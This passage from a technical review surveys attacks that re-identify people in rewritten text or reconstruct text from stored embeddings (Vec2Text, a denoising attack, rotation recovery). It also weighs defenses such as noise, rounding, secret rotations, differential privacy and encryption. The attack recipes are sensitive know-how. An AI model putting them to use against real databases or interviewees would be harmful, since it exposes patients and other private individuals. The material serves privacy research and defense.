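| Earlier method with feedback | 11 of 53 | 12 of 53 | 10 of 53 | 66.3% |
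| AURA, with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B | 2 of 53 | 7 of 53 | 2 of 53 | 76.1% |

AURA protected privacy better than the earlier method and kept more of the useful facts. Its privacy advantage seems to come mostly from the first step. When the researchers limited AURA to the eight standard attributes and used the same language model for both methods, agents identified about 11 people on average under either method, though AURA still kept slightly more of the useful facts. A fixed list of attributes therefore has much the same problem as a fixed list of identifiers, because an unusual project or hobby that isn't on the list may reveal who someone is.

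GPT-5.4-mini made seven identifications from only 53 interviews, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 25%. The agents also weren't adapted to AURA, and an attacker who knew how it generalises details might search more effectively. Owners who have already published a text can't rewrite it again when better models appear.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. Human raters found false information in 13% of the AURA passages they judged, compared with 19% for the earlier method and 50% for the rewrite with brief instructions, though they judged only 16 passages for each of the latter two. In an example the researchers adapted from a real case, someone nearing the end of a doctorate was described as having "recently finished a research project". That might be harmless in a survey of attitudes to AI, but a similar change to a patient's treatment history could matter.

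The first step also has a practical drawback, because its web search for identifying details may send those details to a search company before anyone has made the text safe. A hospital that can't send patient data to outside services could run the rewriting models on its own computers, but it would need another way to find out which details are searchable.

Three of these studies, including AgentDoxx and the AURA tests, come from the same group at Northeastern University. Lermen's team at ETH Zurich and elsewhere found a similar danger using different methods and mostly different data. There is less evidence that rewriting protects against web-searching agents, and that defense needs to be tested by someone who didn't design it.

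### Scrubbing before embedding

An organisation can scrub or rewrite a text x before embedding it. With scrubber s and encoder φ, it then stores the vector φ(s(x)) instead of φ(x). None of these studies reconstructed scrubbed text from its embeddings and then tried to identify the people in it, so most of what follows is inference.

Inverting the embedding of a scrubbed text can, at best, recover the scrubbed text. Suppose two patients' notes differ only in the name, and the scrubber replaces both names with "PERSON". The encoder then receives identical texts and produces identical vectors, so no attack on the vectors can reveal which name was removed. A decoder might still write a plausible name in place of the placeholder, but it would be a guess. Scrubbing text before embedding it therefore protects the details the scrubber catches, however good inversion becomes.

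After scrubbing, Anna Keller's note would still describe her as the only children's heart specialist in her town. An attacker who recovered that description from the vector could look her up as easily as one who stole the scrubbed text. The attacker might recover only part of the sentence, which would make the search harder, but re-identification doesn't need exact wording. Changing the description to "a doctor in a small town" before embedding would protect her much better.

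An attacker may not need to invert embeddings to re-identify people. In the "embedding search only" rows of the table above, Lermen and colleagues matched people by comparing the embeddings of their summaries. At 90% precision, this found 26.3% of the people in the Hacker News test, even though the researchers had removed direct identifiers before embedding. In the before-and-after test, the right person was among the 15 closest candidates out of 10,000 about 80% of the time.

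These measurements come closest to testing scrubbing before embedding, and they show that vectors made from text without names can still link a person's texts. They don't show how well this would work on stolen vectors, because the researchers embedded summaries that a language model had written to bring out identifying traits, and they used the same encoder for both sets of texts. A clinic's database would hold vectors of ordinary notes, most of them about symptoms and appointments. A thief who could query the clinic's encoder could embed public profiles and look for similar notes, but would probably find far fewer reliable matches.

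The way vectors are stored also affects how easily a patient can be re-identified. One short chunk of a scrubbed letter may contain only a single clue, such as a job. If a patient number links that chunk to 50 others, the thief can combine the clues, and the film test suggests that a few more shared details can quickly make someone easier to identify. Keeping the patient number in a separate system would make this harder, although vectors of similar notes might still reveal some of the links.

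If the clinic scrubs the notes before embedding them, a query for "Maria Lopez" can no longer find her notes by their embeddings. The clinic would have to look up her patient number in a protected table first. It would also need to delete any vectors it had made from the unscrubbed notes, including those in backups.

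## Whether noise and compression stop inversion

Scrubbing or rewriting text before embedding protects only the details that the software finds. An operator can instead alter the vectors by adding random noise, storing the numbers less precisely, shortening the vectors or rotating them in a secret direction. Each method is meant to prevent reconstruction without disrupting search. But most tests used attacks trained on unaltered vectors, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and trains for it, can do much better.

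### How noise affects search and reconstruction

The operator adds Gaussian noise by adding a random number from a bell curve to each number in the vector. The standard deviation, σ, sets the typical size of these random numbers. In a vector of d numbers, the noise has length about σ√d. If the embedding has length 1, its cosine similarity to the noisy version is about 1/√(1 + σ²d).

Morris and colleagues added noise to GTR-base embeddings, which have 768 numbers, and ran Vec2Text for ten rounds. They measured search with NDCG@10, which is 1 when the first ten results are in the best possible order. The second and third columns below are calculated for a vector of length 1, and the last two are their results:

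| σ | Length of the noise | Cosine similarity to the original | Search score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.9996 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

With noise of 0.01, the search score falls by only 2%, while BLEU falls to 13% of its former value. With noise of 0.1, search stops working. The paper's main text says that search survives noise of 0.1 and that BLEU drops by only 10%, but the results in the appendix contradict this. The description fits the appendix's row for 0.001, so "0.1" is probably a mistake.

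Noise of 0.01 does little harm to search because it barely changes the similarity scores. A document's score measures how far its vector extends in the query's direction, and the noise shifts that by only about 0.01. The rest of the noise lies in directions that don't affect the score, but Vec2Text uses the whole vector, so that noise affects it too. With noise of 0.1 on both documents and queries, the score shifts by about 0.3, which is enough to scramble the ranking.

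For the same reason, noise small enough to keep search working does little to prevent attribute inference. In the earlier example, a patient's note had a similarity of 0.95 to "diabetes" and 0.76 to "asthma", and a shift of 0.01 would not change which scored higher. Morris and colleagues warn that a low BLEU score doesn't rule out coarser inferences, such as which clinical area a note comes from.

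### Why Vec2Text fails on noisy vectors

Vec2Text turns the difference between the stolen vector and its guess's embedding into edits. In the test above, its models had learned to do this on clean vectors only. An obvious adaptation is to query the protected system and train Vec2Text on the noisy vectors it returns, but Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, show why this achieves little. If the system adds fresh noise to every answer, the difference becomes

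(z − ẑ) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

Here z and ẑ are the clean embeddings of the original and the guess, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the noise in each. As the guess improves, the first bracket shrinks towards zero. The second bracket keeps a length of about σ√(2d), or 0.39 for σ = 0.01, so the corrector ends up editing the text in response to noise. Even a perfect guess would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.93 to the stolen vector, so the attacker also can't tell from the similarity when the text is right.

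The attacker could embed the same guess many times and average the results, which would remove most of ε₂. But the stolen vector contains only one draw of noise, so averaging can't remove ε₁. (This holds only if the operator stores the noisy vector. Adding fresh noise each time someone reads a record would let an intruder average that away too.)

### Learning to remove the noise

DAEI, the attack by Wang and colleagues, puts a denoiser in front of Vec2Text. The attacker trains it in four stages:

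1. Train the denoiser on noisy vectors alone.
2. Train the inverter to produce text from denoised vectors.
3. Train the two together, so that the denoiser keeps details the inverter needs to get the wording right.
4. Train the corrector on differences between denoised vectors.

The first stage is the surprising one, because the attacker has no clean vectors to show the denoiser what it should produce. If h is the denoiser and y is the noisy vector, the attacker wants to minimise ‖h(y) − z‖² without knowing z. A result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, makes this possible. For Gaussian noise, the quantity

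‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

has the same average as ‖h(y) − z‖², and it doesn't contain z. The first term measures how much the denoiser changes the vector. The divergence, div h(y), adds up how strongly each output number responds to a small change in the matching input number.

For an embedding of length 1 with 768 numbers and σ = 0.01, a denoiser that copies its input has a first term of 0 and a divergence of 768. The formula therefore gives 768 × 0.0001 = 0.0768, the squared error of the noisy vector itself. Multiplying every number by 0.93 instead lowers this to about 0.0713, and the attacker can calculate this improvement from noisy vectors alone. A neural network can do more than shrink the vector, because it can learn where real embeddings tend to lie. Wang and colleagues' denoiser cut the squared error by 29% for GTR-base and by 24% for GTE-base, another open encoder.

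That modest improvement made a large difference to the text. The researchers used noise of 0.01 and tested outputs of up to 32 tokens:

| Attack | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, token F1 | GTE-base, BLEU | GTE-base, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, trained on clean vectors | 13 | 50 | 8 | 32 |
| Vec2Text, trained on noisy vectors | 19 | 58 | 12 | 40 |
| DAEI without stage 3 | 36 | 72 | 27 | 59 |
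| DAEI | 49 | 77 | 32 | 63 |
| Vec2Text on vectors without noise | 63 | 87 | 44 | 76 |

On GTR-base, DAEI therefore recovers more than three quarters of the BLEU score that Vec2Text gets without noise. It also worked on kinds of text outside its training data. BLEU on medical exam questions rose from 17 to 49, compared with 67 without noise. On news articles, BLEU reached only 8, but Vec2Text scored just 10 on them even without noise.

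The attacker needs to query the noisy encoder with their own texts and know that the noise is Gaussian. They also need σ, but can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding one text ten times and measuring how much the resulting vectors vary. Even a poor estimate may be enough. Wang and colleagues trained DAEI for a noise level of 0.01, and on GTR-base it still scored a BLEU of 46 at 0.015 and 40 at 0.02. Keeping the noise level secret, or varying it between vectors, would therefore add little protection.

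Many operators would use a public encoder and add the noise themselves before storing the vectors. An outsider couldn't query the noisy version, but could compute clean embeddings with the same encoder and add noise to them. The outsider would then have pairs of noisy and clean vectors, which the attacker in Wang and colleagues' study lacked. Wang and colleagues did not test this case, but it should be easier for the attacker.

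They don't report exact matches or recovered names, and token F1 gives credit for common words, so their results don't show how many private details survive. But Vec2Text scored only 63 on clean GTR-base vectors in their tests, far below the 97 in Morris and colleagues' main test, so a better-trained version of DAEI might recover more.

The same noise level σ disturbs short vectors more than long ones, so an operator can't simply copy a value such as 0.01 from a paper. Noise of 0.01 left GTR-base vectors with an average similarity of 0.92 to the originals, rather than the 0.96 expected for vectors of length 1, which suggests that these vectors were only about 0.64 long.

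### Conflicting results for ZSinvert

Zhang and colleagues had already argued that noise is not an effective defense against ZSinvert, the attack that steers a language model towards the stolen vector. On GTR-base embeddings, the attack's token F1 was 54 both without noise and with noise of 0.01. It fell to 32 with noise of 0.1, but that much noise also makes the embeddings useless for search. Results for the other three encoders were similar.

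This robustness makes sense because ZSinvert ranks candidate texts by their similarity to the stolen vector, which is nearly the same operation as search. Noise that leaves search usable should therefore not stop the attack. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can embed the candidates with the clean encoder, which is realistic when the encoder is public.

Wang and colleagues also ran ZSinvert on noisy vectors. It recovered few of the original words, with a token F1 of 15 on GTR-base and 12 on GTE-base, and BLEU scores of about 1. The embeddings of its reconstructions were still fairly close to the target, with similarities of 0.86 and 0.96 respectively.

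The gap between 54 and 15 is too large to be chance. Wang and colleagues' attacker could check candidates only with a noisy encoder, and the test texts were different, but neither obviously explains such a large difference. The two teams may also have run the correction stage differently. Zhang and colleagues' higher score is easy to overrate, since an F1 of 32 at a noise level that ruins search probably includes many words that any web passage might contain. Noise of 0.01 doesn't seem to make ZSinvert much worse, but how much text ZSinvert recovers is still disputed.

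### Rounding the numbers

Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. In the simpler of two methods that Seputis and colleagues tested, the operator takes the vector's largest number, m, and replaces each number x with the integer

q = round(127x / m)

To search, the system converts each integer q back to mq/127. If m is 0.127, a value of 0.0346 becomes 35 and comes back as 0.035. The method also reduces storage from 32 bits per value to 8, and it has no noise level to tune.

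The researchers ran the released Vec2Text model for GTR-base on five collections:

| Collection | BLEU before | BLEU after | Search score before | Search score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (debate arguments) | 59.1 | 19.0 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| FiQA (financial questions and answers) | 38.5 | 16.0 | 0.207 | 0.206 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 63.1 | 20.7 | 0.246 | 0.245 |
| Quora (questions) | 35.9 | 27.3 | 0.844 | 0.844 |
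| SciFact (scientific abstracts) | 56.6 | 24.2 | 0.261 | 0.256 |

The other method, which also shifts the numbers to use the full range of integers, gave almost identical results. The Quora questions, which were the shortest texts, lost the least.

These results look excellent for the defender, but the effect is puzzlingly large. In the example with m = 0.127, the rounding errors in a 768-number vector would have a combined length of about 0.008. Noise of 0.001 has a length of about 0.03, and it lowered BLEU by only a tenth in Morris and colleagues' test. Rounding that disturbs the vector less than that noise should not cut BLEU by two thirds. A few unusually large numbers in GTR-base's vectors would make the rounding coarser, but even in the extreme case, where one number in a length-1 vector equals 1, the errors would be equivalent to noise of only about 0.002. Someone should repeat this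 experiment before an operator relies on it.

Seputis and colleagues did not retrain the attack on quantized (rounded) vectors. Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) had already retrained Vec2Text on different kinds of vector, including quantized ones, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*. Seputis and colleagues report that quantization also helped against the retrained attack. That result is stronger evidence for the defense because the attack had been trained on quantized vectors.

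But retraining Vec2Text on noisy vectors didn't achieve much either until Wang and colleagues added a denoiser, and none of these studies builds anything comparable for quantized vectors. An attacker who did could also confirm a correct guess, which noise prevents. Rounding is deterministic, so the attacker can embed a guess, round the result by the same rule and compare the integers. If the guess is right, all 768 will match.

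Even at 8 bits per number, a 768-number vector takes up 6,144 bits, far more than is needed to store a short passage.

### Shorter vectors and different encoders

An operator can also compress embeddings by keeping fewer numbers, for example 256 instead of 768. At 32 bits each, 256 numbers still take up 8,192 bits. An attacker who knows the method can shorten their own training vectors in the same way, so shortening can protect the text only by removing details from the vector. Search may need some of those details.

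Zhuang and colleagues included vector length in their comparison, along with noise during the encoder's training and several other design choices. They conclude that some choices protect text without hurting search, while others make it easier to recover. One of their experiments used three versions of DPR, an encoder built for finding passages that answer questions:

| How the encoder produces and compares embeddings | Exact match | Questions answered in the first ten results |
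|---|---|---|
| One summary token, dot product | 43.0% | 74.8% |
| One summary token, cosine similarity | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| Average of all tokens, cosine similarity | 57.9% | 74.5% |

Using a summary token instead of an average therefore lowered the share of perfect reconstructions without reducing search quality. This is useful, but 43% is still far too high for private text.

Zhuang and colleagues also found that half the test passages in the original Vec2Text experiment appeared in its training data, but this had little effect on the results. The released model recovered 94.4% of the original test passages exactly, and 92.2% after the researchers removed the overlap. Each attack they trained took about five days on one NVIDIA H100 graphics card, so a determined attacker could readily retrain one for a particular defense.

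### Secret rotations

Unlike noise and rounding, which both damage the vectors slightly, a rotation turns all the vectors together and leaves the angles between them unchanged. For example, the vectors for the two sentences about knees, (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0), have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96. A quarter turn makes them (−4, 3, 0) and (−3, 4, 0), and their similarity is still 0.96. If the operator applies the same secret rotation to documents and queries, search returns the same results, but a thief who embeds a guess with the public encoder can no longer compare it with a stolen vector.

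Zhuang and colleagues propose a secret transformation for each user that preserves the ranking of results, and they say it completely removes the risk of reconstruction. That conclusion depends on the attacker not having the secret and not being able to work it out.

If the secret sits on the same server as the vectors, an intruder who copies both can undo the rotation. Deleting a secret doesn't always destroy it. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues warn in *Ghost Vectors* (2026) that an ordinary deletion in SQLite, a widely used database program, can leave encryption keys recoverable from the disk.

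Chakraborttii and colleagues also deleted 500 records from a Chroma database and could still extract all their vectors from its files. An operator who adds noise or a rotation to an existing collection must therefore make sure that the unprotected originals no longer remain in storage.

Leaked pairs of texts and vectors also reveal the rotation. If the attacker knows the encoder, they can compute the unrotated embeddings of the leaked texts and solve for the rotation that turns them into the stolen vectors. For vectors of 768 numbers, 768 independent pairs determine it exactly. A customer who can upload documents before stealing the database can create these pairs without a leak. Giving each customer a different rotation limits the damage, because one customer's pairs don't reveal another's rotation.

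*ALGEN* considers two defenses, multiplying the vectors by a secret matrix and shuffling the order of their numbers. A fixed shuffle does nothing against ALGEN's own attack if the leaked vectors are shuffled in the same way, because the least-squares fit accounts for the new order. The same holds for any invertible matrix, apart from a small effect if the operator then rescales the vectors.

Without pairs, a thief could try to align the rotated collection with ordinary embeddings of similar text, as vec2vec and mini-vec2vec do for two different encoders. This should be easier for a rotation, which preserves the similarities between texts exactly, while those similarities match only roughly across two encoders. Dar's mini-vec2vec already looks for a rotation, though Dar didn't test it on a secret one. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), which uses secret rotations to hide text from a company running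 a language model, acknowledges that an unknown rotation stops an attacker from directly matching vectors to words but doesn't rule out attacks that first recover the rotation or learn an alignment.

### Shuffling and merging the vectors of a page

Systems that store about a thousand vectors per page have two more possible defenses, shuffling the vectors and pooling them. Liu, Zhang and Xiao, whose attack redraws a page from its vectors, tested both. The vectors are normally stored in reading order, so an attacker can tell where on the page each one belongs. Shuffling hides that order without affecting search, which matches each part of the query to the most similar vector wherever it is stored. Pooling here means merging similar vectors until a third or a ninth of them remain. Search kept 99.2% of its score with a third of the vectors and 97.8% with a ninth.

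At first both worked well. But each vector also carries traces of where its square was on the page, since the encoder looks at the whole page at once. The researchers trained a second model to predict the row and column from the vectors, which needs no manual labelling because anyone can run the encoder on public pages. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.8 rows and 4.5 columns, compared with 12.6 and 11.3 for a random order. They then put the vectors back in the predicted order and redrew the pages:

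| Stored vectors | Words recovered | Original page ranked first among 19,252 |
|---|---|---|
| In order | 47.4% | 98.4% |
| Shuffled | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| Shuffled, order restored | 23.1% | 93.5% |
| Merged to a third | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Merged to a ninth | 8.1% | 0.5% |
| No redrawing, most similar training page used instead | 23.4% | 19.9% |

Restoring the order almost completely undid the protection against identifying the page, but not the protection of its words. The 23.1% is no better than the result in the last row, where the attacker picks a similar public page. The redrawn pages contained more of the original's numbers, capitalised words and acronyms, 21.2% compared with 14.6%, so some of the page's own details came through. On a second system, restoring the order raised the share of pages ranked first only from 0.6% to 11.2%. An operator can't rely on that remaining protection, because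 a better position model may undo it.

Pooling held up much better. The researchers adapted the attack by training separate models on merged vectors, but it still did worse than picking a similar page. They did not try to work out where the merged vectors belonged, the step that defeated shuffling. They also did not test noise, quantization or secret rotations on these page indexes.

The merged vectors still leaked some information. With a third of the vectors left, the original page typically ranked 496th among the 19,252, whereas chance would put it near the middle. As with ordinary embeddings, a thief who has a copy of a document can also check whether the database contains it, by encoding the copy and merging its vectors in the same way.

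## What differential privacy and encryption can guarantee

Researchers tested noise, rounding and merged vectors against particular attacks, so a better attack can overturn a good result, as the denoiser built by Wang and colleagues did for noise. Differential privacy and encryption have mathematical proofs that also cover attacks nobody has invented yet. The strength of these guarantees depends on the proofs' assumptions and, for differential privacy, on the value of the privacy parameter epsilon.

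### Differential privacy and an attacker's odds

Suppose a random procedure M turns a text x into whatever a company stores, such as a noisy vector. M satisfies local differential privacy if, for any two texts x and x′ and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Local differential privacy protects each text before anyone else receives it. In the central form, a trusted company keeps the original texts and adds randomness only to results about many people, such as the number of notes that mention diabetes. The central form doesn't suit a vector database, which has to return particular records.

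A survey technique from the 1960s shows how local differential privacy works. Each person secretly flips a coin before answering an embarrassing yes-or-no question. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and let the second flip decide their answer. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes 75% of the time, and someone whose true answer is no says yes 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Nobody can be sure of any one person's true answer, but a researcher with thousands of responses can estimate how many people's true answer is yes.

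Epsilon caps how much an attacker can learn. Seeing the output can multiply the odds of any suspicion by at most e^ε, whatever else the attacker knows. If an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient has diabetes, the odds are 1 to 9, and the cap works out as follows:

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | The 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% |
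| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% |

At ε = 10, the proof no longer rules out an attacker inferring private information with near-certainty. An attacker may still fail, but because the attack is difficult rather than because the guarantee prevents it.

### The noise an embedding would need

Consider an operator who adds Gaussian noise to embeddings of length 1. Two such vectors can point in opposite directions, so they can differ by up to Δ = 2. Gaussian noise also needs a small allowance, δ, which goes on the right-hand side of the definition and is roughly the chance that the cap fails. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula gives

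σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε = 2 × √(2 × 11.74) ≈ 9.7

That is the noise for each number in the vector, so in a vector of 768 numbers the noise has a length of about 270, while the embedding has a length of 1. Search stopped working when the noise per number was only 0.1. The standard formula slightly overestimates the noise required, but an exact calculation still gives about 7.5 per number, which is too much for search to work.

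Now take noise of 0.01, which keeps search working, and ask what ε it provides. The formula above isn't valid for large ε, so this calculation uses a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy:

1. ρ = Δ² / (2σ²) = 4 / 0.0002 = 20,000
2. ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) = 20,000 + 2√(20,000 × 11.51) ≈ 21,000

The guarantee then caps the increase in an attacker's odds at a factor of e^21,000, or roughly 10^9,100. Singling out one 128-token text from all possible ones takes a factor of only about 10^570. A cap this high guarantees almost no privacy, because it allows an attacker to go from complete ignorance to certainty.

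Noise of 0.01 would not stop even a simple attack, so a loose bound isn't to blame. Suppose an attacker has narrowed a note down to two versions whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.95, which puts the vectors about 0.32 apart. The attacker picks whichever is closer to the stolen vector, and is wrong only if the noise has moved that vector more than halfway towards the other candidate. With noise of 0.01, that would take a shift of 16 standard deviations, which effectively never happens. With noise of 9.7, the attacker would pick correctly only about 54% of the time even if the two vectors pointed in opposite directions.

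Epsilons also add up. If an operator splits a letter into 200 chunks and protects each with ε = 1, the simplest rule gives ε = 200 for the whole letter.

### Letting the protection weaken with distance

Local differential privacy has to make any two texts hard to tell apart, however different they are. *Element Level Differential Privacy* (2019) argues that ordinary differential privacy can be stronger than people need, since it hides even the difference between someone who sends hundreds of emails a day and someone who has never typed a word.

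When local differential privacy is applied to single words, every word must have a real chance of turning into every other word in the vocabulary, so hardly any of the meaning survives. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations* (Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses a relaxed version, metric differential privacy, which replaces the cap e^ε with e^(ε·d(x, x′)), where d is the distance between the two inputs. The idea comes from location data, where an app might hide which street you are on but not which country.

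With ε = 10, the cap is e^3.2, or about 24, for two embeddings that are 0.32 apart. For two opposite embeddings, it is e^20, or about 485 million. An attacker may therefore learn the subject of a text but should have more trouble telling two similar versions of it apart.

Their method works on text, one word at a time:

1. Look up the word's vector in a fixed table.
2. Add random noise with density proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖), where z is the noise vector.
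3. Output the word whose vector is closest to the result.

Classifiers trained on the altered text lost less than 2% of their usefulness on yes-or-no tasks. But the paper "makes no claim to provide privacy guarantees in the traditional sense", because ε means something different for each distance measure.

The relaxation doesn't work for whole-text embeddings either. In n dimensions, this kind of noise has an average length of n/ε, so at ε = 10 a 768-number vector would get noise with an average length of about 77. To reduce that to the length of the noise at σ = 0.01, the operator would have to raise ε to about 2,800.

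Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022) object to the word-by-word approach on several grounds in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*. If each word gets its own ε, a sentence of n words can use a total of nε. The metric version hides this because the distance d is summed over the words and grows with the length of the text, while ε itself still looks small. The output also has as many words as the input, so it reveals the input's length, and the guarantee can't cover two texts of different lengths.

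The replacement words often don't fit the sentence. When Mattern and colleagues tested Feyisetan and colleagues' method at ε = 8, 17.3% of words changed type, for example from noun to adjective, which means a likely grammatical error about every six words. At ε = 10, 7.8% changed type. Word order never changes, so a writer's habit of using many subordinate clauses survives. Mattern and colleagues report that word-replacement methods like this one gave little protection against advanced attempts to identify authors.

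Some words may stay the same even after noise is added to their vectors. *A Differentially Private Text Perturbation Method Using a Regularized Mahalanobis Metric* (2020) warns of a severe privacy breach when the unchanged words are sensitive. A word is most likely to stay the same if it is rare and its vector lies far from all the others, because the original word is then still the closest match to the noisy vector. An unusual surname or the name of a rare disease could easily be such a word.

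### Aiming the noise at one concept

When noise is added evenly across an embedding, most of it falls on numbers that have little to do with the secret. SPARSE, a defense by Tsai and colleagues, uses the method described earlier to find the numbers most sensitive to a concept, then adds more noise to those and less to the rest. The owner decides what counts as sensitive, which in most of the tests was named entities.

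These are the results for GTR-base embeddings at ε = 10. The first group of columns shows the share of sensitive words that Vec2Text recovered, and the second the score on the collection's usual task, which is judging sentence similarity for STS12 and search for the others:

| Collection | Recovered, no noise | Recovered, even noise | Recovered, SPARSE | Task, no noise | Task, even noise | Task, SPARSE |
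|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 (sentence pairs) | 60% | 22% | 19% | 74 | 61 | 65 |
| FiQA (finance) | 77% | 35% | 32% | 34 | 22 | 23 |
| Quora (questions) | 89% | 57% | 34% | 84 | 70 | 82 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 88% | 30% | 12% | 32 | 27 | 30 |

SPARSE does better than evenly applied noise in every row, and much better on Quora. On FiQA, it still lowers the search score by almost a third. Raising ε to 20 restores that score to nearly normal, but Vec2Text then recovers 53% of the sensitive words. In hospital notes at ε = 10, SPARSE cut the recovery of diseases from 70% to 18% and of patients' sex from 88% to 28%.

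Tsai and colleagues retrained each attack on the output of each defense, so their attacker adapted, though without a denoiser like the one in DAEI. Their results also show that testing only against the best-known attack can underestimate how much text leaks. Without noise, Vec2Text was a better attack than a small classifier that only predicts which words are present. On STS12 at ε = 10, however, Vec2Text recovered 19% of the sensitive words and the classifier recovered 30%.

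The formal guarantee deserves less weight than these measurements. The proof uses a distance that counts differences in the lightly protected numbers as very large, so it allows an attacker to see them. The researchers show that the guarantee matches that of even noise up to a constant, but with their settings the constant can be as large as 1,000. The published noise formula also seems inconsistent with the results. For even noise at ε = 10, it gives a noise length of 77, which should have ruined the task scores for vectors of length 1. The researchers presumably scaled the noise or the vectors, in which case their ε of 10 isn't the ε in the formula.

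### Defenses that learn to hide the text

*Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes Eguard, a defense with no formal privacy guarantee. Eguard uses a trained network to convert each embedding into a new one of the same length. Training aims to weaken the statistical link between the new embedding and the text while keeping the embedding useful for chosen tasks.

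A GPT-2 decoder reconstructing film-review sentences from T5 embeddings scored a token F1 of 94% without protection and 5% with Eguard. Eguard only slightly reduced accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative, from 94.3% to 93.8%. Two methods based on differential privacy limited the decoder's F1 to 7% and 9%, but they cut classification accuracy to 55% and 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Eguard also worked on three OpenAI encoders, where the F1 was 4% to 5%.

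The researchers tested two adaptive attackers, both with access to the defense. One trained its decoder on many protected vectors and reached an F1 of about 6%. The other trained a network to undo the conversion and recovered less than 8% of tokens. They tested both only on the film reviews. Protection and accuracy dropped noticeably when they applied an Eguard network to an encoder it hadn't been trained for.

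These figures look almost too good. An attacker who ignored the vector and always guessed common words might well beat 5%, so a score that low could mean that the decoder failed to train. Eguard also preserved the ability to find matching questions, at 96.7% compared with 96.9% without it, so related questions must still have similar protected vectors. ZSinvert, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, needs little more than that similarity and a way to run guesses through the defense, but nobody seems to have tried it on Eguard. The paper also describes Eguard as weakening the link between vector and text, while its equations maximise that link, probably because of a sign error. This would be easy to check against the code, but *DeepInvert* (2026) reports that there is no open-source implementation.

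*TextCrafter* (2025), another learned defense, trains a private network to choose the noise. It assumes that the attacker can't access this network, which rules out the most important adaptive attacker, one who can.

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* describes a method that never stores the document's vector. A language model writes ten questions or phrases that someone might use to search for the document. The operator embeds these queries, shuffles them among the queries for other documents, and keeps a separate list of which query belongs to which document. On ten collections of 32-token texts, the average word overlap between Vec2Text's output and the original fell from 0.91 to 0.27. The search score changed by −0.075 to +0.038.

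The researchers' adaptive attacker gathers the ten most similar vectors, inverts each one, and has a language model piece the document together. This raised the overlap to 0.34 on average and 0.45 at worst. But low overlap is a poor measure of privacy here, because the queries have to cover what the document is about, and together they contained about 65% of its words. For Maria Lopez's note, "vet in Oban with leukaemia" would be an excellent search query, but it would also reveal the whole secret.

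### Private rewriting

An owner can also rewrite the text under differential privacy before sharing or embedding it. Anything computed from the rewritten text, including its embedding, keeps the same guarantee. Newer methods use a language model to choose replacement words that fit their context.

Li and colleagues tested one of these, DP-MLM, on the 53 Anthropic interviews they had used for AURA. At ε = 10 per token, three web-searching agents identified nobody, but the text kept none of the useful pairs of facts. At ε = 140 per token, the text kept 59.3% of the pairs, and the agents identified 8, 10 and 4 of the 53 people. AURA has no formal guarantee, but with an open-weight model it kept more of the pairs than DP-MLM did at ε = 140, and the agents identified fewer people.

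An ε of 140 allows the odds for a single token to rise by a factor of more than 10^60, though the vocabulary contains only tens of thousands of tokens. Any protection at that setting comes from how the rewriting works, as it does with AURA, rather than from the privacy guarantee. Owners who want a meaningful guarantee have to accept text that is useless for most purposes.

Language models also weaken the older word-by-word methods, because the unchanged words can reveal the ones that were changed. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) studies this weakness and warns of the dangers of using such methods on whole documents. If "sertraline" becomes "aspirin" in a sentence about depression, a reader who knows that the text has been altered can make a good guess at the original word.

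Mattern and colleagues propose paraphrasing whole sentences with a language model, adding randomness as the model picks each word. The paraphrase can differ from the original in word order and length, and the method outperformed the word-by-word methods in their experiments. The privacy guarantee still weakens as the model writes more words.

### Computing on encrypted vectors

Encryption protects the vectors from anyone without the key, without adding noise to them. The simplest form encrypts the disk, so someone who steals a backup can't read it. But the database has to decrypt the vectors to search them, and the hosting company or an intruder on the running server can read them while they are decrypted.

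Homomorphic encryption avoids that step because the host can do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. In a toy version, far too weak for real use, the secret key is 100,003. To encrypt 3, the customer adds a random multiple of 100 and a random multiple of the key, for example 3 + 200 + 5 × 100,003 = 500,218. In the same way, 4 might become 4 + 100 + 7 × 100,003 = 700,125. The host adds the two encrypted numbers and gets 1,200,343. The customer divides this by the key and gets a remainder of 307, whose last two digits, 07, are the sum of 3 and 4. Multiplication also works, since the product of the two encrypted numbers leaves a remainder of 21,112, whose last two digits, 12, are 3 × 4.

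A host can compute the similarity of two vectors of length 1 using only addition and multiplication. But the remainders grow quickly, from 203 and 104 to 21,112 after one multiplication, and decryption fails once they exceed the key. Real schemes therefore use very large numbers. One common setting packs up to 4,096 values into two lists, each with 8,192 coefficients of about 200 bits. Five 768-number embeddings then take up a total of about 410 kilobytes instead of 15.

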